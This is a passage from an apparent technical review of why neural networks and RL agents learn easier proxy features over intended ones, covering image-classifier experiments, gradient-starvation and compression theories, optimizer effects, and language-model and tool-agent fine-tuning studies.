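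Finding the harder of two features with a probe is some evidence that the network uses it, but finding the easier one is very little evidence. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with lists of zeros and ones, a probe could read the easy feature fairly well even when that feature was unrelated to the label, but could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

### How long the effect of early training lasts

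The early work mostly attributed feature preferences to the features and the architecture. Park and colleagues argue that training history also matters, especially how reliable a cue is while the network is forming its first rules. They trained networks in two stages. In the first, they controlled the probability that a texture matched the label. In the second, the texture predicted the label very reliably.

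With handwritten digits, the first stage had a lasting effect. After one pass through the second-stage data, a small convolutional network was tested on images whose texture conflicted with the digit. It classified the digit correctly in 63% of them if the texture had matched the digit in 25% of first-stage images, and in 13% if it had matched in 75%.

With photographs, the benefit vanished almost immediately. Some networks were first trained on images whose textures matched the class only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Before the second stage of training, these networks chose the texture in 7% of conflicts. They chose it in 83% after one pass through the new data and in all of them after 48 passes.

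One possible reason is how well the networks had learned the objects. Before the second stage, the photograph networks identified the object correctly in only 31% of conflicts, so using the texture could still remove many errors. A new cue can do little to improve a network that already classifies almost perfectly, which resembles the inhibition that Brown and Young found in maze agents. The amount of training also differs, because one pass through a large set of photographs involves many more updates than one pass through a small set of digits.

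Blurring or otherwise degrading the early images did not help if the texture still predicted the label. The networks needed examples in which the texture indicated the wrong label.

To test persistence in another way, Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks on images where only shape, size or orientation predicted the label. They then changed the weights by a random amount and retrained the networks on images where all the cues agreed. After small changes, the networks kept their original preference, but larger changes shifted them further towards colour. Networks that initially preferred colour kept that preference even after large changes.

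So in a testbed, a few early levels with the coin in random places might not protect an agent that then trains for a long time on levels with the coin at the end. It is safer to include some random-coin levels throughout training.

### What carries over to agents

None of these experiments tested an agent that acts. Their findings about perception should carry over best, because agents that work from images use similar convolutional layers. An object that covers more pixels or stands out more from the floor should be easier for an agent to learn, just as it is for a classifier. The CoinRun critic, which followed the large end wall instead of the small coin, fits this expectation better than the actor does, because the actor seems to have learned a direction of movement, which has no size on the screen.

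The image-classification experiments provide little evidence about whether a model will learn to rely on an object or a place. In most of them, the researchers positioned the objects randomly so that position would not predict the label. A designer cannot use a comparison of colour with shape to determine whether "north" is easier to learn than "the key".

Training also differs, because a classifier gets the correct answer for every picture, while an agent gets an occasional reward and has to learn which moves led to it. The agent's behaviour also determines which pictures it sees, and in CoinRun many of them do not show the coin. The coin's absence from those pictures could matter, since in the experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, features present in 10% of the examples explained less of the networks' activity than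 equally difficult features present in half of them.

The ranking of features in image classifiers may not carry over to agents, even when the features are the same. Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers relied on colour over shape, but Brown and Young's maze agents usually followed shape. The cause could be the pictures, the network or the fact that the agents had to act. A researcher could test this by replacing the outputs of the agents' network with labels, training it on the same maze pictures to tell a red cross from a blue ring, and then showing it a blue cross and a red ring. If this classifier also relied on shape, the pictures or the network would be the likely cause. If it relied on colour, something about learning to act must have favoured shape.

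## Theories of why the easier feature wins

The image experiments show that classifiers tend to follow the more available of two features, but not why. Part of the reason can be seen even in logistic regression, one of the simplest models that learn by gradient descent.

### Two features of different sizes

Suppose every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features, x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y. Each feature always gives away the label, so the two are perfectly correlated, but the first is twice as large. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct:

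m = 2w₁ + w₂

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. With a step size of η, each step increases w₁ by 2ηg and w₂ by ηg, where

g = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The factor g is the same for both weights, so the first weight always grows twice as much as the second. If both start at zero, their ratio stays 2 to 1 throughout training. With weights 2c and c, the first feature contributes 2 × 2c = 4c to the margin and the second contributes c. The model therefore follows the first feature whenever the two point to different labels.

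A larger feature gets a larger weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the larger feature, so features of sizes a and b contribute in the ratio a² to b². Saliency has the same squared effect in Brown and Young's latent policy gradients. When a is twice b, the smaller feature still supplies a fifth of the margin, but that is never enough to change an answer. From its answers alone, the model would look as unaffected by the smaller feature as the networks that Yunis describes were by the photograph beside the digit.

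Real networks start from random weights, so chance also plays a part. Write the weights as w₁ = 2c + d and w₂ = c − 2d. The margin is then 5c, so training increases c but never changes d. In a conflict, the score in favour of the first, larger feature is 3c + 4d, so that feature usually wins once c has grown enough. If the features are the same size, the c term disappears and the sign of d, which depends only on the random seed, decides every conflict. This fits the roughly even split between seeds when agents in black mazes chose between a red and a green line.

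### Why linear models can look unbiased

Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear models, which seems to contradict this calculation, but their data were different. Their features matched the label at most 90% of the time and were only partly correlated, so the features often disagreed in training. Because of these disagreements, a single pair of weights minimizes the loss. Doubling the size of a feature halves its best weight, so its contribution stays the same. A linear model trained for long enough will therefore give the same answers whatever the sizes of the features.

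When the features are perfectly correlated, the training data do not determine the weights. The weight pairs (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0) and (0, 2.5) all give a margin of 2.5 and therefore the same loss, but when the features conflict, the first two pairs follow the larger feature and the third follows the smaller. The model's inductive bias determines which pair it learns. Most goal misgeneralization testbeds have perfectly correlated features, so the finding about linear models does not apply to them.

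### Gradient starvation

In the example, with a step size of 1, the factor g falls from 0.5 to 0.08 after one step. The model is already fairly confident, mostly because of the larger feature, so little error is left for learning the smaller one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

Their theorem is about how often features occur. One feature is present in every example of a class, and a second, equally informative feature is present in only a share λ of them. Training stops when the model's confidence on the class reaches 1 − δ. The model's confidence on an example that has only the rarer feature is then at most

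1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ)))

If the rarer feature is present in one example in ten and training stops at 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%. But in a testbed both features are present in every episode, so λ is 1 and the limit is 1 − δ. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the network to neglect either feature.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues made every dog photograph in a training set brighter and every cat photograph darker. A network trained on these photographs classified all the altered test photographs correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The researchers suggest that brightness starved the other features because it was more frequent than details such as whiskers. But every cat photograph also contained features of a cat, and the brightness change affected every pixel, so the size of the signal seems at least as good an explanation.

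Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the theory to features of different strengths. They assume a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. They then split what the network can learn from the training data into independent directions, which they call features. A direction's strength s is larger if a small change of the weights along it changes the outputs more. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response z₂ to feature 2:

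dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that, in a two-class problem with two weakly coupled features, making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Something similar happens in logistic regression. When the larger feature grows from 2 to 3 and the smaller stays at 1, the smaller one's share of the margin falls from a fifth to a tenth.

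A designer cannot apply this theorem directly to a key and a corner. In the logistic example, all the training data lie along the direction (2, 1), so the theory's only feature is a mixture of the designer's two. Hermann and colleagues also object that this kind of strength combines predictivity with availability.

To test their explanation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming so confident from the strong feature alone that it stops learning others. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour agreed with the label 80 or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% in the test, and one with the new penalty scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

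The penalized network still learned colour. On coloured pictures without a digit, both networks gave the answer that matched the colour about nine times in ten, but the penalized network was much less confident, so the shape of a digit could override the colour. This is good evidence for starvation when the correlation is imperfect. However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, which in a testbed would mean tuning on the separating test. The penalty would not help in the logistic example, because it depends only on the score and so would limit c but leave the contributions at 4 to 1.

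### Feature strength and the number of exceptions

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition that combines a feature's strength with its reliability. The intended feature always matches the label and has strength β_c. The proxy has strength β_s and matches the label in a share α of the training examples. Early in training, the proxy dominates if

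β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples where the proxy is right minus the share where it is wrong. The condition also follows from the first step of logistic regression, when g is 0.5 for every example. Each exception then cancels one ordinary example, and the strengths are the squared sizes, 4 and 1. The larger feature takes the lead if 4(2α − 1) > 1, that is, if it is right in more than 62.5% of examples.

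When the correlation is perfect, α is 1 and the condition becomes β_s > β_c, so the stronger feature takes the lead. This can't be used to predict which feature will lead until someone measures the strengths, which Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave undefined. Their proof also assumes a very wide network with separate parts for the two features. They offer evidence from an ordinary network, which they trained to tell land birds from water birds. They recorded its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, and the response to the background developed much faster.

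Because the condition covers only early training, it misses the later effect of exceptions. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun levels lowers 2α − 1 only from 1 to about 0.96, yet it cut failures of objective to about a third. The factor g may explain this. Suppose a logistic model has reached weights of 2 and 1, and the larger feature is the proxy. Ordinary examples then have a margin of 5 and a g of 0.007, while exceptions have a margin of −3 and a g of 0.95. If 2% of examples are exceptions, they contribute about three times as much to the weight updates as the other 98%. Exceptions therefore gain influence as the model learns the proxy. This is only an analogy, because the coin agent trained on reward rather than labels.

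### The kernel argument for nonlinear networks

Training barely changes the individual weights of a very wide network, so learning from one example changes the network's output for another in proportion to a fixed function of the two examples, called the neural tangent kernel. Hermann and colleagues studied this kernel instead of the network itself to compare linear networks with networks that use ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

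They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a slight rescaling of each feature. In a linear network, it is equally sensitive to both, whatever their sizes. In a ReLU network, it is more sensitive to feature 1 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

In this formula, a is a feature's amplification and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the more amplified one. μ is about 1.04 for a predictivity of 0.85 and 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9, so the network is equally sensitive to both features if the less predictive one is amplified about 24% more than the other.

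When two equally predictive features have sizes 2 and 1, the linear function in the paper's first theorem gives them contributions in the ratio 4 to 1, as gradient descent does in the logistic example. Rescaling a feature only multiplies this function by a constant, which does not change the measure of sensitivity. The theorem therefore does not show that a linear network gives both features equal influence when they conflict.

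The result for ReLU networks indicates which feature is favoured but gives little information about how strongly. The first eight derivatives of the measure are the same for both features, and they first differ at the ninth. The proof also assumes a two-layer network, tightly clustered classes and a simplified kernel. The experiments comparing nonlinear with linear networks are stronger evidence that nonlinearity matters.

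Changing a network's activation function can change its simplicity bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that learns a new activation function for each task. For image classification, the learned functions were nearly identical to ReLU and similar standard choices. For tabular data and some cases of shortcut learning, functions that favour more complex solutions worked better.

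### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, start from a different idea. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender can transmit a model that predicts the labels, followed by corrections. Apart from noise that no model can predict, the total cost in bits is

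L + N·D

L is the length of the model, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. The theory assumes that a network learns the model that needs the fewest bits in total.

With little data, a simple model wins because L is small. With more data, a complex model that predicts better can pay for its length. The switch happens at

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

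If the complex model takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the simple one and saves 0.1 bits per label, the network should switch to it at 20,000 examples. When the two features are perfectly correlated, both models predict equally well, so the complex model saves nothing per label and the network never switches. More training levels of the same kind should therefore not move an agent from an easy proxy to a harder intended feature.

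Marty and colleagues estimate L by training networks on one feature at a time, with the other features shuffled, and adding up the extra errors the networks make on new examples before they have fully learned the feature. A feature is simple in this sense if a network needs few examples to learn it. Wolnitza and Dellen made a similar comparison but counted passes through the data instead. Neither measure depends on the separating test.

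The theory was tested on networks trained to classify coloured digits. With few examples, the networks relied on colour, and with more examples they switched to the digit's shape, which predicted the label better. A second version added a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did but required the network to memorize many patterns. In this version, more data moved the networks from the digit to the watermark. More data can therefore hurt if the designer's intended feature is simpler but less predictive. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976 across all settings.

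The theory considers only models that use a single feature, so it predicts sudden switches, whereas the real networks changed gradually. In the logistic example, it would predict that the model uses only the larger feature, which is quicker to learn, even though the smaller one contributes a fifth of the margin. That contribution could matter if a later stage of training rewarded only the smaller feature.

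### What counts as simple

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects several definitions of simplicity from earlier work. A feature may count as simple if the boundary between its classes has few straight pieces, if a small network can learn it, if a probe can read it from an untrained network, if a short program can compute it, or if it consists of low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across an image. Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions.

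Logistic regression on two features of different sizes is one of the exceptions. Each feature needs one boundary, one weight and practically the same program, so the two are equally easy under definitions based on the function alone. Yet a model trained by gradient descent still relies more on the larger feature. Definitions based on how quickly a particular network learns a feature predict this, and they are more useful to a designer who wants to know what a particular agent will do.

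Frequency and size can also conflict. A fine texture that covers a whole picture is complex by frequency but highly available by pixel count. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images that people classify by fine detail, such as tissue samples and textiles. Their networks relied mostly on a few low-frequency components, although higher frequencies were more predictive. Removing some of the low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images.

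The advantage of simplicity depends on the network, even when it is clear which feature is simpler. In Paren, each feature is a string of d bits. The label depends on whether half of the bits, chosen at random and fixed for the whole dataset, contain an odd or even number of ones. No single bit is informative, so longer strings are harder to learn. This was true for both transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks), but transformers performed better with noisy labels and worse with long strings. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and a different training setup, so the architecture may not be the only cause. When Paren gave the networks two competing features, the difference between the architectures was slight.

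The compression account leaves out training time, which also affected the results of these experiments. With 10,000 training steps and 18-bit strings, transformers scored 76% on new strings after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50% after training on 80,000. Those trained on 80,000 examples had not learned their training set either, scoring 51% on it. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformers with 80,000 examples scored 100%. More data can therefore move a network to a complex feature only if training lasts long enough for the network to learn it.

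### The choice of optimizer

Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. In the logistic example, this cancels the difference between the two gradients, so both weights grow equally. The larger feature still contributes more, but by 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Implementations of PPO usually use Adam, so theories of plain gradient descent may overstate how strongly an agent will prefer one feature over the other.

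*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, with a newer optimizer called Muon. Muon treats each layer's update as a grid of numbers, splits it into independent directions and makes them all equally strong. In the paper's simplified theory, gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones, while Muon learns them all at the same rate.

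In one experiment, researchers used SGD and Muon to train convolutional networks on the same images of handwritten digits, each with an extra bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. When the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness and measured each network's best accuracy on digits without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was dim, but worse when it was bright. This is because SGD learns the stronger feature first, so it learns a bright pixel early and a dim one late.

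So a designer cannot make a testbed fair just by choosing an optimizer that treats features equally, because equal treatment helps the intended feature when it is weaker and hurts it when it is stronger. The comparison also takes each network at its best point in training, which a designer could find only by running tests that separate the features. In the two-weight logistic example, Muon would change nothing, because each update has only one direction, (2, 1).

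Batch size may also affect which feature wins. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias. Their theory assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features.

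It is unclear how this argument would work under perfect correlation. Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that matches the label exactly, and both features match it exactly in a testbed's training data. In the logistic example, every batch pushes the weights in the same direction, (2, 1), so the batch size cannot favour either feature.

### When the agent produces its own data

Nearly all of these accounts assume a fixed set of labelled examples, which an agent does not have.

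When the agent makes only a single choice, reinforcement learning still favors the larger feature, as supervised learning does. Suppose the logistic model picks the rewarded one of two actions with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient of the expected reward is then p(1 − p) times (2, 1), while supervised learning gives (1 − p) times (2, 1). The extra factor p slows learning while the agent rarely succeeds, but it doesn't change the ratio of the weights.

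Starvation should also carry over. Once the agent succeeds in every episode, its rewards match the critic's predictions and PPO has almost nothing left to correct, however little the agent has learned about the coin. This fits the inhibition that Brown and Young found. If so, the coin in CoinRun should become easier to decode only until the training reward levels off, which researchers could check by probing copies of the network saved during training.

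The agent's own behaviour matters more when it faces several kinds of situation. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses an agent that must learn a different action in each of two situations, using partly shared weights. If the agent chooses correctly 50% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second, the paper's equations give a rate of improvement of 0.10 in the first and −0.006 in the second. With supervised learning, the rates are 0.025 and 0.117. The agent improves where it already succeeds and gets slightly worse in the other situation, while the supervised learner improves mostly where it is weak.

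The situations Schaul and colleagues studied are separate tasks rather than two features of one goal, so applying their result to CoinRun is speculative. The first situation might correspond to moments when the coin is off the screen and running right is enough, and the second to moments when the agent has to notice the coin. Reinforcement learning would then widen position's early lead over the coin. They found that the problem disappears when the data come from random behaviour or when the learner is given the correct answers. If this effect is part of the cause, a network trained to copy a skilled player's moves in the same levels should therefore depend less on position.

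Exceptions also work differently in reinforcement learning. The compression account counts every example equally, and in supervised learning each exception comes with the correct answer. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin gets no reward, which makes its recent moves less likely but does not show which moves would have been better. It learns that only if it happens to touch the coin. This happens often in CoinRun, where even the baseline agent picked up a randomly placed coin in more than half of the test levels, and that may be one reason so few exceptions were enough there. If the misplaced coins were always far from the agent's usual path, the same 2% would probably correct the agent much less.

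## Language models and tool-using agents trained on correlated cues

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights, but developers pretrain language models to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune the models, which means training them further on a narrower task with labelled examples or rewards. By the time a model receives its first reward, some features of a text are already easy for it to use and others are hard.

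Part of the difference comes from how often things occur in the pretraining text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models store facts such as the capital of France. They found that how often such facts appear in the pretraining data is closely connected to whether a model encodes them linearly, so that a simple probe can read them. Hardly anyone knows how often a phrase occurred in a model's pretraining text, so the designer of an experiment has to test the model itself to measure how easy a cue is for it, whereas the designer of a maze can see how large the key is.

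### Counting ease in bits

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how easy a feature is to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe to read each word's part of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and it was 93.7% accurate. When they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags, it was 96.3% accurate. The second probe had memorized the tags, so its higher accuracy doesn't mean that ELMo encodes random tags better than parts of speech.

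Their alternative is description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 1,000 sentences, but only Alice knows which of them have a certain feature. She sends the first 100 labels uncompressed, at one bit each. Both then train the same classifier on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. After every batch they retrain on all the labels so far. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The total is

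L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the current classifier gives to the correct label of each later sentence.

Invented numbers can illustrate the earlier contrast between sentences that contain "dog" and sentences in which "dog" is the subject of "run". For both features, the first 100 labels take 1 bit each. For the first feature, those 100 examples might be enough for the classifier to give every correct label a probability of 0.98. The other 900 labels then take 0.029 bits each, for a total of about 126 bits. For the second feature, the probability might be 0.6 after 100 examples and 0.9 after 400. The next 300 labels then take 0.74 bits each and the last 600 take 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 412 bits. A classifier trained on all 1,000 sentences might be equally accurate on both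 features, but the second takes more than three times as many bits because the classifier needs more examples to learn it.

By this measure grammar is easier than the random tags, at 173,000 bits against 302,000.

To compare two features, Lovering and colleagues divide the proxy's description length by the intended feature's. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to learn. If "dog" is the proxy in the example, the ratio is 126/412, or about 0.3. They also fine-tune the whole language model for each measurement instead of freezing it, so the description length roughly measures how fast the model learns each feature alone. Marty and colleagues' measure of simplicity in image networks is nearly the same quantity.

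Correlated features can mislead a probe in a language model, as they can in the key world. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical categories, which a probe can partly recover from word identity. Lovering and colleagues guard against the most obvious case by measuring the intended feature on sentences that all contain the proxy, so the proxy cannot help the classifier.

Researchers can also apply description length directly to the ambiguous data. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) compares two rules that both fit all the training examples but give different answers on new ones. It creates two extended versions of the training data, one following each rule, and treats the network as biased towards the rule whose version takes fewer bits to encode.

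### Grammar judgements with a matching cue

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the intended feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing the verb to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical and leaves only the proxy.

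The researchers built 20 datasets of this kind. Each began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, so both features predicted the labels equally well. The researchers then introduced sentences with only the proxy, at rates from 0.1% to 50%. For each pair of features, they looked for the lowest rate at which the model's answers became almost perfect.

The easier the intended feature was to learn relative to the proxy, the fewer exceptions the models needed in training. The rank correlation between the ratio of the proxy's description length to the intended feature's and the rate of exceptions needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. At the highest ratios, the models classified proxy-only sentences correctly even when training contained none. In most cases the ratio also predicted behaviour better than either feature's description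 length alone, so measuring only the intended feature is not enough.

In an artificial version, the share of exceptions needed varied widely with the intended feature. A small network without pretraining classified lists of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the proxy. Exceptions in 0.1% of the lists were enough when the intended feature was the presence of a 1. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even with a large share of exceptions.

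Lovering and colleagues point out that these correlations do not show that extractability causes reliance. They suggest first training a model on a related task to make the harder feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model uses that feature more. For example, training on sentence structure might make subject-verb agreement easier to extract.

### Film reviews written for reward

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the same idea with rewards instead of labels. Their main experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters.

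GPT-2 received the beginning of a film review, usually with a short marker in front, and wrote the next 48 tokens (words or parts of words). It was rewarded for positive text if the intended feature was present and for negative text otherwise. A second language model scored the sentiment, and PPO updated GPT-2 using the reward. Cruz and colleagues used six pairs of features and measured each feature's description length in bits.

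| Intended feature | Proxy | Bits for proxy | Bits for intended feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash in front | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" in front | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
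| Dash in front | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

In the condition without evidence, every training prompt had both features or neither, while the separating prompts had only one. A model that follows the proxy writes positive text when only the proxy is present and negative text when only the intended feature is present, so it gets little reward on either kind of prompt. Average reward on the separating prompts rose with the ratio, as expected from the extractability claim.

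The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles exchanged. The model followed the dash when it was the intended feature, even with no exceptions in the training prompts. When the dash was the proxy, the model earned high reward on prompts with only a dash once half of the training prompts were exceptions. A designer who ran just one of these experiments could conclude that reinforcement learning reliably finds the intended goal, or that it hardly ever does, depending on which experiment they ran.

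Six pairs are a small sample, and the two with dollar and hash signs are nearly identical. Cruz and colleagues found a similar relationship with a larger version of GPT-2, although they reused the small model's description lengths. They also found it in a second task based on toxic language, with four pairs whose ratios ran from 0.29 to 3.42.

### How many exceptions GPT-2 needed

The exceptions were again prompts with only the proxy, and the model had to write negative text for them. When the intended feature was among the easiest, the model did well on such prompts regardless of how many it had trained on. The model needed exceptions in 1% of the 24,576 training prompts (about 250) for the pair with "film" and "movie", 5% (about 1,200) for the rating pair, and 50% (about 12,300) for the pair with the number of spaces.

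The order agrees with the ratios, but the ratios of 0.65 and 0.57 each have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the ranking of those two pairs is uncertain. The 50% figure has a more serious problem. The prompts that are not exceptions are split evenly between those with both features and those with neither. If p is the share of exceptions, following the proxy is therefore right for 1 − p of the prompts, and always writing negative text is right for (1 + p)/2, which is higher once p is above a third. At 50%, always writing negative text is right for three quarters of the prompts, compared with half for following the proxy.

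In this task, GPT-2's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. So the exceptions stopped the model from following the dash, but there is no sign that it learned to use the number of spaces instead.

On prompts with only the intended feature, more exceptions helped in the rating task but generally not in the others. One reason may be that the exceptions were all proxy-only prompts. However many of these the designer adds, every training prompt still fits both "write positive text if the intended feature is present" and "write positive text if both features are present". Only prompts with the intended feature alone could rule out the second rule, and the training data contained none.

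Cruz and colleagues suspect that the rating task went better because both of its features correspond to specific tokens at specific places in the prompt. The meaning of the ratings could also have helped. A rating of 9/10 usually comes with a positive review, so the model's earlier training already inclined it to continue in a positive tone.

They also left out runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They argue that this is standard practice, since people normally use a fine-tuned model only if it improves on the original. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict how the models people use will behave. But if training fails more often when the intended feature is hard, the averages for the hard pairs come from an unrepresentative set of runs.

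The researchers also trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to write rising or falling sequences of digits, a task that made it easier to isolate a single proxy. With a ratio of 1.01, exceptions in 10% of the prompts were enough for the model to earn a reward above 0.9 out of 1. With a ratio of 0.29, the model never did well at that rate. The model also had more trouble than Lovering and colleagues' supervised network with prompts that contained only the intended feature.

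### Newer evidence from larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and one study of models that size is a narrow basis for a claim about reinforcement learning in general. Experiments on larger models support the broader idea that features that are easy to read from a model before fine-tuning shape what it learns, but they do not test an intended feature against a proxy.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations the models already knew, such as the continent of a city, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on some cities and asked it about others. A model that learns "crab" for Paris can use the continent to work out the answer for Munich. It could also memorize the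 word for each training city, which would give it a perfect training score but wouldn't help with Munich.

Every model learned its training examples perfectly. Across 70 relations, accuracy on new examples correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the relation, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how often the subjects occurred in pretraining text. A model may therefore be able to state a fact and still not use it when learning something new.

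*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports a related result for strong models trained on labels from weaker ones. Linear-probe accuracy was a much better predictor of how well this training would work than the strong model's ordinary loss. Both studies use linear decodability instead of description length, so they do not directly test the ratio that Cruz and colleagues used.

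### Web searches triggered by a tag

A language model that can use tools has to choose actions, so it resembles the maze agents more than a model that only writes reviews does. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as the small GPT-2. The agent could search the web or run Python code. Its training set had 500 factual questions, where searching is useful, and 500 maths problems, where Python is useful. The training method sampled eight attempts at each question and reinforced those that earned above-average reward. The reward depended only on the final answer.

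In each run, the researchers attached one cue to every question of one kind. The factual questions got a made-up web index number, the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The maths problems got the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, or the tag "CODE". None of these cues affects which tool a question needs.

To measure reliance on a cue, Yang and colleagues gave the trained agent the same question with and without it:

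Δ = P(tool | question with cue) − P(tool | same question without cue)

They tested the search cues on maths problems, where a search is unnecessary. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used in training, the agent trained with the web index cue searched 40.1% of the time with the cue and 0.9% without it, a rise of 39.2 percentage points. On problems like those in training, the rise was 19.9 points. For agents trained without any cue, the rise was at most 1.8 points.

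The agents trained with code cues did not run noticeably more Python on factual questions. To find out why, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues, attaching the code cues to factual questions and the search cues to maths problems.

| Meaning of the cue | Attached to factual questions: rise in searches on maths | Attached to maths problems: rise in Python use on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 7.7 to 39.2 points | −1.2 to 2.2 points |
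| Code | 0.0 to 3.5 points | −0.3 to 5.2 points |

Only one of the four combinations produced a clear shortcut. The 5.2 points in the bottom right are barely more than the 4.1 points for the matching agent trained without a cue. Even at its strongest, the web index cue led to searches on fewer than half of the maths problems, so the content of the question still mattered.

Such a shortcut can go unnoticed because an agent may search needlessly, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web index cue and 84.4% without it. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, the rise fell to 0.3 points or less. The penalty works because it makes the reward depend on whether a search is needed, so the cue no longer predicts reward as well as need does.

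More exceptions also weakened the shortcut, but it took many of them. Yang and colleagues used the instruction about answer tags as the cue and varied the share of cued questions that were factual. When all the cued questions were factual, searches on maths problems like those in training rose by 21.7 points. The rise was still 11.7 points with 20% exceptions, and it disappeared with 30%. Far fewer exceptions had a large effect in CoinRun, perhaps because missing a coin reduces the reward more than searching unnecessarily does. The tool-using agent was also trained for only 30 steps of 64 questions, so it saw each question only about twice and had little opportunity to learn from the exceptions.

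### Meaning and competence

The tool-use results are hard to explain by ease of detection alone. All six cues are fixed strings of text, and a probe could probably detect any of them almost perfectly. Their description lengths should therefore be similar, though Yang and colleagues did not measure them. Yet only the search cues produced a clear shortcut when the cues were attached to the same factual questions.

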